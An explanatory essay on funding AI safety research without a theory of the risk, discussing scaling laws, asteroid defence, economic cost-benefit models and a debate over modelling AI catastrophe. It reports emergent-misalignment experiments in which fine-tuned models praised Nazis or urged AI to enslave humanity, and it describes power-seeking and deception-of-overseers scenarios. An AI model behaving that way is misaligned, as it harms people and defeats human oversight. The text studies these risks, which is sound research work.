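# Whether AI safety research is worth funding without a scientific theory of the risk

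## What AI safety research is, who pays for it, and what a theory would supply

AI safety research is meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The harm may affect one person, as when a chatbot gives a patient bad advice, but the argument over funding mostly concerns systems that could kill great numbers of people, either by their own action or through misuse. The worst outcome is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and the chance of this happening is called existential risk. Writers on the subject associate this risk mainly with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, and with the difficulty of alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend.

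No established theory gives the probability of an AI catastrophe, how it would happen or what would prevent it. Philanthropists, governments and companies fund AI safety research anyway. Defenders of the spending compare it to insurance, which people buy without knowing whether their house will burn. Critics answer that insurers know how often houses burn, and that nobody can target spending at a danger nobody has properly described. Both sides rely on some idea of what a theory would add, which is easier to specify after examining what the money buys now.

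### The main kinds of research

Most of the systems are large language models. These are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers that developers set by training rather than by hand. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the outputs they want. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls pretraining a much simpler and less interpretable process than designing software from scratch, and describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing what it produces. Most of the difficulties below arise because nobody programs the resulting abilities one by one.

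Research on training methods tries to make models behave better by improving the reinforcement-learning stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), lists being helpful, honest and harmless among the things models learn at this stage, along with solving science problems and writing code. Researchers change the rewards, examples or written principles and check whether behaviour improves. This work also makes products more pleasant to use, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for much of it.

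Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves under test. METR, a nonprofit that specialises in them, tests, among other things, how well public models can do AI research. Its latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show those abilities rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The work is not especially expensive. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each main line of work could usefully receive around $5 million for 2026. One of those lines was a regular assessment of whether the leading companies' systems pose a significant near-term risk of escaping human control.

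Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside a trained model and how this produces the model's behaviour. The models it studies already exist, and researchers can inspect their internals.

Theoretical alignment research is mathematical or conceptual work on aligning advanced AI in general, with few or no experiments on existing models. A typical problem is how to specify an agent that lets its operators switch it off even when it could gain by stopping them.

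### Who pays, and how much

A few organisations provide most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. The figures in the table are rounded, and those for 2026 are estimates made in the middle of that year.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
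| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

The columns add up to about $540 million for 2025 and almost $1.8 billion for 2026, more than three times as much. Both totals are approximate. Some of these organisations give to or through one another, so a little of the money is counted twice. Longview's 2026 figure is an estimate made by doubling what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes, and the share that will count as AI safety is partly a guess. The totals include training programmes, policy work and career grants as well as research.

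Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about three-quarters of the 2025 total. It gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and finds most of its grants through its own staff's research rather than through applications. If a few dozen people there misjudged the risk, their mistake would therefore affect the direction of a large part of the field. Recent public attention to AI has done little to change this, because most of the growth in funding, apart from the OpenAI Foundation's, comes from funders who were already giving.

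Governments pay for less of this research, though their role is growing. The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2025 the institute and several partners opened a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also employ their own safety teams. The cost of those teams is hard to compare with the philanthropic figures, because work that makes a model safer often also makes it a better product.

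### What a theory lets a funder do

A hard scientific theory here means an agreed, quantitative and tested account that predicts cases not yet observed. With such a theory, a funder can estimate how much a grant will reduce the danger before awarding it. Asteroid defence comes about as close to this as any field that deals with catastrophes.

The first thing a theory would supply is the likelihood of harm, as orbital mechanics does for asteroids. In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that might hit the Earth in December 2032. Orbital mechanics predicts an asteroid's position years ahead from its present position and speed. Because observations fix these only within limits, astronomers compute many orbits compatible with the data and see what share of them end in a collision. By mid-February 2025 NASA had put that share at 3.1 per cent. Within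 about a week, further observations had reduced it to a few thousandths of one per cent. Astronomers could improve the estimate by observing more, and nobody had to argue about priors or worldviews.

Physics can then be used to estimate the damage. A stony body 60 metres wide has a mass of around 290,000 tonnes. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so at 17 kilometres a second the asteroid would arrive with about 4 × 10^16 joules, the energy of roughly ten megatons of TNT. That is enough to destroy a city but far too little to end civilisation, and a funder can scale the response to the expected damage.

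The remedy has also been tested. On 26 September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft, with a mass of a little under 600 kilograms, struck Dimorphos at about six kilometres a second. Dimorphos is about 160 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid. Each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes before the impact. NASA had set a change of 73 seconds as its threshold for success, and telescopes measured a change of about half an hour. The change was so large because the impact threw rubble backwards and the recoil pushed the asteroid further, making the total push between two and five times the spacecraft's own momentum. Theory alone had not determined that multiple, which depends on what the asteroid is made of, so NASA had to hit one to measure it. Even in the model case, then, one of the crucial quantities came from an experiment that cost about $325 million, which NASA paid for before knowing the answer.

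Asteroid defence thus has answers to three questions that apply to any proposal to spend money guarding against a catastrophe: how likely the harm is, how it would happen, and whether the remedy works. The rest of the dispute over AI safety funding is largely about how much spending is justified when the answers are poor, and whether some kinds of research can improve them.

### Scaling laws and what they leave out

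AI does have quantitative regularities, and the best known are the scaling laws. They concern a model's loss, a measure of its average error in pretraining: how little probability, on average, the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. (Perplexity, a word that turns up often in this connection, is the same quantity on another scale.) Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the standard version in 2022, and later work such as *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from it:

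L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of adjustable numbers, or parameters, in the model, and D the amount of training text, counted in word fragments called tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to many small training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both ten times larger, which takes about a hundred times the computation, lowers the loss to 1.81. Making both ten times larger again, with another hundredfold increase in computation, lowers it only to 1.75.

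The formula is an achievement because it lets a company run cheap experiments to forecast, before paying for an expensive model, how well that model will predict. Kaplan recommends using loss for this purpose. The formula also implies that progress should slow, since steadily growing inputs should bring smaller and smaller drops in loss. In 2026 that expectation failed for at least one leading company.

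In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws had suggested a slowdown, as had much commentary. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines declaring scaling dead and the release of GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people and seemed to confirm those headlines.

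In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) gives three reasons for caution about the measurement: OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens partway through the series, it admits that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, though thezvi doubts this. If the break is real, it may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that one large model around March 2026 then put two years of accumulated research to use, with unused computing power available for further increases. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact.

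If he is right, the scaling law was not false, but its constants apply only to one way of building and training a model, and that way has changed. Patel and Han (2026) estimated the effect of such changes in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took the published model designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on various combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. No one could have predicted either number from the formula in 2019.

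For a funder worried about harm, a more serious limitation is that a model's loss doesn't establish what it can do, let alone how it will behave. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's figures, pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and the later model's much greater abilities came from the training that follows pretraining. The break in 2026 shows the reverse mismatch. METR's researchers observed that the loss data turn suddenly while two indexes of general capability, ECI and MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use long stretches of their own output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, remarked when the data came out that no one had predicted which abilities would appear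 at which level of loss, which seems fair. The law also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers try to make a model honest and harmless.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on behaviour test more directly whether anyone can foresee how a model goes wrong. In the most discussed of these, *Emergent Misalignment* (early 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to behave well, and trained it further on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. None of the examples dealt with ethics, politics or the place of AI in the world.

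The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. Some praised Nazi leaders or recommended that AI enslave humanity. On a broader set of questions, fixed before the test, the rate was about 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on equally insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. This suggests that the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect, and that the assistant's apparent intent in providing it mattered.

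Before publication, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. The team reports that respondents rated the real findings as highly surprising. The survey was informal, and its organisers had an interest in the answer. However, it recorded expectations before the result was public. Such a record is not usually available, and it avoids the common problem that people find a result obvious once they know it.

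Later work has strengthened the evidence that emergent misalignment occurs but made its cause less clear. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models trained narrowly on medicine, finance and sports respectively. The researchers asked each model 168 questions from outside its training subject, eight times each, and found that 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned, so the effect is not limited to training on computer code. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, also found the effect in models trained on material with no malice in it, from which they learned odd but harmless aesthetic or scatological preferences. The researchers drew 150 answers to each of eight questions and had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment. They counted an answer as misaligned if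 it scored above 50 on coherence and below 30 on alignment. The rates were 5.88 per cent for the aesthetic preferences and 4.52 per cent for the scatological ones, compared with the 4.01 per cent another group had reported after training on deliberately misaligned code.

That is hard to reconcile with the simple interpretation of the original control conditions, in which the model learns bad intent from the examples and generalises it. The one name may cover several different phenomena. Some of the low rates may also reflect where the researchers drew the line between a strange answer and a misaligned one. Reported rates run from about 4 to about 35 per cent, but they come from different models, questions and scoring rules, so they aren't directly comparable. No one has a formula that predicts the rate from a set of training examples, although such a formula exists for loss.

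AI safety researchers have found by experiment a repeatable way in which a well-behaved model starts to behave badly, though they only partly understand it. This is still far from a mechanism for catastrophe, since a chatbot that talks about enslaving humanity has not taken any step towards doing it.

Researchers can test remedies for any fault they can produce in the laboratory. The teaching-purpose condition amounts to a small remedy with a measured effect, because changing the request removed the misbehaviour even though the code stayed insecure. After DART, an engineer can apply the same momentum equation to a larger asteroid, allowing for what it is made of. AI safety researchers have no comparable equation for predicting whether a result from GPT-4o will hold in a system several years more capable.

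### A theory in the making

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the missing theory is on its way and that parts of it are already visible. They cite simplified networks whose learning mathematicians can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width in which the behaviour becomes tractable, empirical regularities such as scaling laws, progress in separating the effects of the many settings engineers choose, and patterns that recur across quite different models. They call the coming theory learning mechanics. They see complexity as the obstacle, but they are optimistic mainly because nothing about training is hidden. Anyone with the model can record every weight and every update, and few sciences can observe their subject so fully.

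The paper says its theory should give safety work rigorous foundations and support interpretability research the way physics supports biology. If that is right, funding this sort of basic theory also funds safety, although few safety funders would have counted it as safety work ten years ago. But the paper also says that understanding "remains primitive" and that engineers still find their methods mostly by trial and error.

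They also say to expect predictions of coarse statistics of learning that are accurate on average, rather than guarantees about the worst case. An engineer choosing the size of a model needs averages. But a catastrophe might come from behavior that a model shows once in a million conversations, or only in a situation that no test included, and an excellent theory of the average could leave the probability of that behavior unknown.

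## The argument that safety spending is worth it as insurance

Defenders of AI safety spending who compare it to fire insurance rely on four premises:

- An AI catastrophe would be an enormous loss.
- The probability of one is not negligible.
- Spending on safety removes some of that probability.
- The cost is small beside the expected loss that the spending removes.

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If spending an amount C lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, and the catastrophe would cost L, the spending is worth it when Δp × L is greater than C. For a loss of $1,000 trillion, spending a billion dollars is worth it if it lowers the probability by more than one in a million. The total risk matters only because it limits how much risk the spending can remove. Even if the chance of disaster is one in ten, this argument doesn't justify spending that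 fails to reduce it.

The comparison with insurance is also rather loose. An insurance policy can be worth buying even if the premium exceeds the expected loss, because it pays out after the fire, when the householder needs money most. Safety research is more like a sprinkler system, because it makes a disaster less likely if it works but cannot compensate anyone after extinction. A cautious householder has much less reason to overpay for a sprinkler of unknown quality than for a policy, because if the sprinkler fails he loses both the house and the price of the sprinkler. So the argument needs evidence that safety spending works well enough, on average, to repay its cost.

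The first two premises alone produce very large estimates of what society should give up to eliminate the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a 1 per cent chance that advanced AI kills everyone at once, together with a 1 per cent chance that people cannot correct it and it kills everyone 50 years later. It calculates that society should give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year, for ever, to eliminate both risks. For a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction, with fast growth and a moderate discount rate, the figure is 87.5 per cent. But these figures assume that the spending would make AI completely safe, which nobody can guarantee.

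### Covid-19 and the value of a life

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to include the effect of the spending. He begins with Covid-19, which killed about 1.3 million Americans. By his reckoning the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. Many AI experts put the risk of catastrophe at least that high, so a similar outlay might be reasonable. (Where such estimates come from is a separate problem.)

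Jones doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount. The comparison is also weak because 0.3 per cent is roughly the toll with the precautions in place. The benefit of the 4 per cent was preventing further deaths, and the toll doesn't show how many were prevented.

His second starting point is firmer. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules, a figure they infer mainly from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If people face this risk once in the next ten to twenty years, that comes to between 5 and 10 per cent of income a year. Again, this is what removing the whole risk would be worth.

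### Jones's model

In the model, a representative person has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. At the end of a period of T years, ten in the baseline, humanity faces the danger once, and either dies out or survives. The person chooses x to make the following as large as possible:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

Here u is the satisfaction that consumption brings during the period, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the value of the life that follows survival, and β discounts that future by about 1 per cent a year. Spending more means consuming less now in return for a better chance of having a future. Jones assumes that the probability of extinction follows this curve:

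δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx)

δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk which unlimited spending could remove, N is the number of people each spending x, and α is the effectiveness of the spending. The exponential term equals 1 when x is zero and shrinks towards 0 as x grows. The risk therefore falls from δ0 towards a floor of (1 − φ)δ0, and each extra dollar achieves a little less than the one before.

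Nobody has measured α, so Jones sets it using a more intuitive quantity, ξ, which is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. The formula is αN = −T·ln(1 − ξ). In the baseline, the total risk, δ0, is 1 per cent, half of it is removable (φ = 0.5), and ξ is also one half. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the total risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. With T at ten years, αN is 6.93.

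The last ingredient is the value of life. Ten million dollars is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, and the model discounts the future, so the figure that enters the calculation is about 122, which Jones rounds to 120. Call it v, and set income equal to 1. The best x is the one at which the last unit of spending gains exactly what it costs:

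αN·φ·δ0·v·exp(−αNx) = 1/(1 − x)²

The right-hand side grows as x grows, because giving up a dollar hurts more when there is less left to consume. With no spending, the left side is 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122, or 4.2, and the right side is 1, so the first dollar spent is worth about four times its cost. The two sides are equal, at about 1.41, when x is 0.158, so the optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. Spending that much removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67 per cent chance of extinction.

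Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Case | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains, % |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

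He also solves the model ten million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The risk varies between 0 and 2 per cent, the removable share between none and all, and ξ between 0 and 0.99, with every value in each range equally likely. Optimal spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. It is at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in about a third.

This average is less robust than it sounds. Drawing ξ evenly between 0 and 0.99 means being 99 per cent sure that spending a year's GDP would remove more than a hundredth of the removable risk, which is a confident opinion about research nobody has done. Each run also finds the best spending for someone who knows the true values, but a government has to choose one budget without knowing them.

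### When the best amount is zero

Spending anything at all is worthwhile in the model only if the first unit brings in more than it costs:

αN·φ·δ0·v > 1

With v at 120 and baseline effectiveness, the product 6.93 × 0.5 × 120 is about 416, so spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 1/416, or 0.24 per cent. Most people who worry about AI would say it does. But the threshold depends heavily on effectiveness. If a year's GDP would remove only 1 per cent of the removable risk, αN falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent should then spend nothing.

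The published figures also use inconsistent units, because the equation counts the effect of ten years' spending but only one year of the cost. Eliminating the removable half of the baseline risk is worth 0.5 per cent of 120 years' consumption, or 0.6 of a year's GDP, so that is the most anyone should pay to do it. Yet spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP, and the reduction in risk it buys is worth 0.4 of a year's GDP. Counting the whole cost multiplies every threshold by ten.

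| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | Threshold as the model stands | Threshold counting all ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 1% | 17% | none: never worthwhile |

When the cost is counted in full, optimal spending at Jones's baseline risk of 1 per cent is zero. The argument still works at higher risks, because the spending he published for any given risk is optimal for a risk ten times as high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At those risks, with his other assumptions unchanged, optimal spending is 8.3 or 15.8 per cent of GDP. Jones repeated in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school that a 1 per cent risk is plenty to justify large spending, but that claim no longer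 holds. He also said in the interview that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The conclusion depends heavily on how effective the spending would be, which Jones has to assume without a theory of the risk to supply the figure. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks over the effectiveness figure in Jones's rough calculation. Lashkari admired the boldness of Jones's paper but pointed out that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment against AI risk would be.

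More elaborate models have the same gap. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines a regulator who divides an AI company's computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. In Gan's main scenario, moving more computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, it falls to 14. Gan also finds that the regulator loses little by fixing a constant share for safety before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also speeds up the development of stronger models. This result would be useful to anyone who has to act without a theory, but it holds only for the range of possibilities Gan tested, and the model assumes throughout that safety research lowers the danger.

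### What the first billion dollars buys

The philanthropic funders expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026. That is 0.006 per cent of American GDP, and nobody is about to spend 8 per cent, so the relevant part of the curve for these funders is its very beginning.

On Jones's baseline curve, spending a billion dollars, about one thirty-thousandth of a year's US GDP, removes 0.0023 per cent of the removable risk. This lowers the chance of extinction by about one in nine million, which saves 39 lives in expectation among 340 million Americans. Jones values a life at $7.5 million by the time the danger arrives, so the benefit is a little under $300 million. On these assumptions, the first billion costs more than it is worth to Americans, and the same is true up to at least the tenth billion because the curve is almost straight near zero.

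However, there is no particular reason to think the curve has this shape. An exponential is simple and gives diminishing returns. It would suit a task like building sea walls, where builders protect the most exposed stretches of coast first. Research may be different, because one discovery can solve a problem outright and nobody knows beforehand how much work that discovery will take.

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an essay from the Global Priorities Project, offers a model for such cases. It treats a problem as having a fixed but unknown cost: spending less than this achieves nothing, and spending this much solves the problem completely. If people are ignorant even of the order of magnitude, a natural starting point is to spread the probability evenly across orders of magnitude, so that a cost between $1 billion and $10 billion is as likely as one between $10 billion and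 $100 billion. Suppose the field has already spent z without success and the most the solution could cost is y. The chance that raising total spending from z to z′ brings success is then

ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z)

Every doubling of the total is equally valuable, so money does most good while the total is small.

Suppose the field has spent $3 billion so far, and y is set so that spending a year's GDP would have an even chance of solving the problem, in line with Jones's assumption that it would remove half the removable risk. The next billion then has about a 1.6 per cent chance of success. That is almost 700 times what it achieves on Jones's exponential curve, and it raises the expected number of American lives saved from 39 to more than 26,000. Both calculations use the same size of risk and the same effect for a year's GDP, and differ only in how that effect is distributed between earlier and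 later spending.

Jones's own paper contains a similar disagreement. Before introducing the curve, he makes a rough calculation in which 1 per cent more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its value, and concludes that a budget of 1.8 per cent of GDP could be optimal. His curve implies that, at present levels of spending, the same increase would have an effect about fifty times smaller.

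The even spread across orders of magnitude is also questionable, because it presupposes that a solution exists. If the chance of that is only one in five, the next billion is worth a fifth as much. According to the essay, some problems also combine a task of unknown difficulty with a large, predictable amount of routine work, and spending less than the routine work costs cannot solve them. Alignment might be such a problem, for example if any solution would need a long series of expensive tests. However, some useful work is clearly cheap. METR estimates the cost of each of its main lines of work at $5 million, although measuring a model's abilities lowers the risk only if somebody acts on the result.

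Both curves assume that extra spending never makes things worse. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, asked what it assumed about risk reduction per dollar, and worried that a sudden $100 billion a year would do net harm. The commenter pointed out that many people working on AI risk accuse one another of increasing it. If some of these accusations are right, Δp can be negative.

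### A cost-benefit case for the living

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the ordinary cost-benefit test that American agencies use for road safety. Arguments about extinction often rely on the vast number of people who might live in the future, but Shulman and Thornley want an argument that a democratic government could accept. Most voters would not make extreme sacrifices to ensure that future generations exist.

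They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and get a risk of at least 17 per cent over a century, or 1.85 per cent over a decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

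Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against all three dangers, costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume that it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the reduction saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate in official guidance. The benefit shrinks to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About $517 billion of it goes to Americans who are already alive.

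Most of these assumptions are conservative, which makes the calculation more persuasive than one that depends on favourable assumptions. If the reduction is 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, and the value of a life and the discount rate are set at more typical levels, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The estimate of risk reduction is again the weak part. To support the figure of 0.1 points, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This makes clear what the number means but gives little reason to believe it. The figure is also far more optimistic than Jones's baseline, in which $400 billion would reduce AI risk by less than 0.005 points. The two calculations cover different dangers, but that alone is unlikely to explain a roughly twentyfold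 difference in risk reduction per dollar.

Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley list, about $300 billion is for protection against pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures have independent support. Shulman and Thornley argue that these measures would pay for themselves by preventing pandemics no worse than Covid, which have come about once a century. AI safety has no comparable record to support it, and the record of vaccines and disease surveillance is not evidence for funding it.

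A funder can still test the AI part separately by asking how much it would have to achieve. At the same prices, and counting only Americans now alive, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk of global catastrophe by about one in 50,000. The insurance argument is strongest in this form, because the funder only has to judge whether the effect reaches this small threshold. Without a theory, that is still a matter of judgement, but it is much easier than choosing a value for α.

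### Whether the price of a life fits extinction

All these calculations price extinction as the sum of individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly against the danger but doubts that this price reflects what people will pay. The usual figures come from risks such as car crashes, where those who pay are largely those who benefit. During Covid, people who stayed at home protected themselves first, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give its own citizens priority. But a country that pays to prevent extinction bears the full cost and shares the benefit with every other country, so the others have a reason to let it pay.

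Chevalier compares the value Jones assumes for a life with what the government has spent on asteroid risk. She guesses that NASA's programme, at a cost of about $3 billion, has halved the yearly probability of an impact devastating to the United States, from 2.4 to 1.2 in a million. Over ten years this saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, so the government has in effect paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's figure. Her calculation treats an asteroid that could destroy one city as if it would kill everyone in the country. Leaving such asteroids out raises the price to about $1.2 million per life, which is still a sixth of Jones's figure.

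Chevalier leaves open two explanations for the low spending. People may mind extinction less than the sum of the deaths it involves, or they may be bad at judging small probabilities, in which case the government should spend more on asteroid defense as well. Her evidence is therefore more relevant to whether governments will pay than to whether they should.

Programmes to prevent different catastrophes also have to be paid for from the same income. Giving up 15 per cent of consumption to prevent one catastrophe makes the next sacrifice more painful, so even if five programmes each pass a cost-benefit test alone, it may be best to fund only three. This matters for spending on Jones's scale, but hardly at all for $10 billion.

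The $10 million a life benchmark is wrong for philanthropists, who provide much of the money. Another commenter on the forum post pointed out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. Shulman and Thornley's package, at $400 billion for a 0.1-point cut in the chance of at least 5 billion deaths, costs about $80,000 a life worldwide. That is cheap by a transport department's standards but sixteen times the charities' price. To match the charities, the $10 billion for AI would have to lower the risk by one in 2,500 instead of one in 50,000. The comparison is a little unfair to AI safety, since the charities could not absorb unlimited sums at $5,000 a life, and a donor who also cares about future generations would accept a smaller reduction.

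## Whether the risk can be estimated without a theory

Jones assumed a 1 per cent risk, and Shulman and Thornley combined other people's published estimates. None of these numbers came from a tested model. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in May 2023 on EconTalk, a podcast hosted by the economist Russ Roberts. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) shared the show's summary of his view, which is that people who fear an AI catastrophe need a more convincing case and are too willing to strengthen the state to reduce an uncertain risk.

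Readers of LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk, discussed his complaint under the title *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*. Cowen had said that with Covid and climate change, anyone can examine the published models, dispute their assumptions and check them against data. He had asked many well-informed people for a model of how AI would end the world, and as far as he could tell, nobody had produced one in about twenty years.

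That was wrong, if a simple model counts. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post pointed to a 2022 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

- Powerful AI that plans and acts towards goals becomes feasible (65 per cent).
- People have strong incentives to build it (80 per cent).
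- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (40 per cent).
- Some of the misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways (65 per cent).
- Humanity permanently loses control of its future as a result (40 per cent).
- This loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The commenter doubted that Cowen would like the model because it requires every step to happen, which seemed the wrong form for AI risk. The product does leave out any other route to catastrophe. A worse problem for Cowen's purposes is that all six numbers are Carlsmith's own judgements. He has made his assumptions easy to criticise, but nobody can test them against data.

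Another reader wrote a small simulation in which alignment improves at first and then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The reader sent it to Cowen, and they agreed it was cool but not evidence.

A commenter made a more promising suggestion, which was to model only one part of the problem, the speed at which a system could improve itself. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines supply the material for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until the ore runs out. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, can also produce a better version of itself, but nobody expects it to improve at a runaway pace. The commenter wanted to know which of the two AI development resembles, and proposed comparing the answer with the scaling laws. They added that a model needs more work if it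 implies that a self-improving AI should have destroyed everyone in 1982.

Other readers thought the demand was mistaken. One called any such model a "pretense of knowledge", a phrase from Friedrich Hayek, an economist Cowen likes to cite. Another imagined someone ten million years ago warning that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two groups lived on different continents, a ground sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate. The warning would have had to rely on a speculative story about apes inventing weapons. Yet most ground sloths died out not long after people reached the Americas, and hunting is one of the main suspected causes.

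The example shows that some real dangers could not have been modelled in advance, but it was chosen with hindsight. Someone telling speculative stories ten million years ago could have invented thousands of extinctions that never happened, and the example gives no way to tell the true story from the others.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

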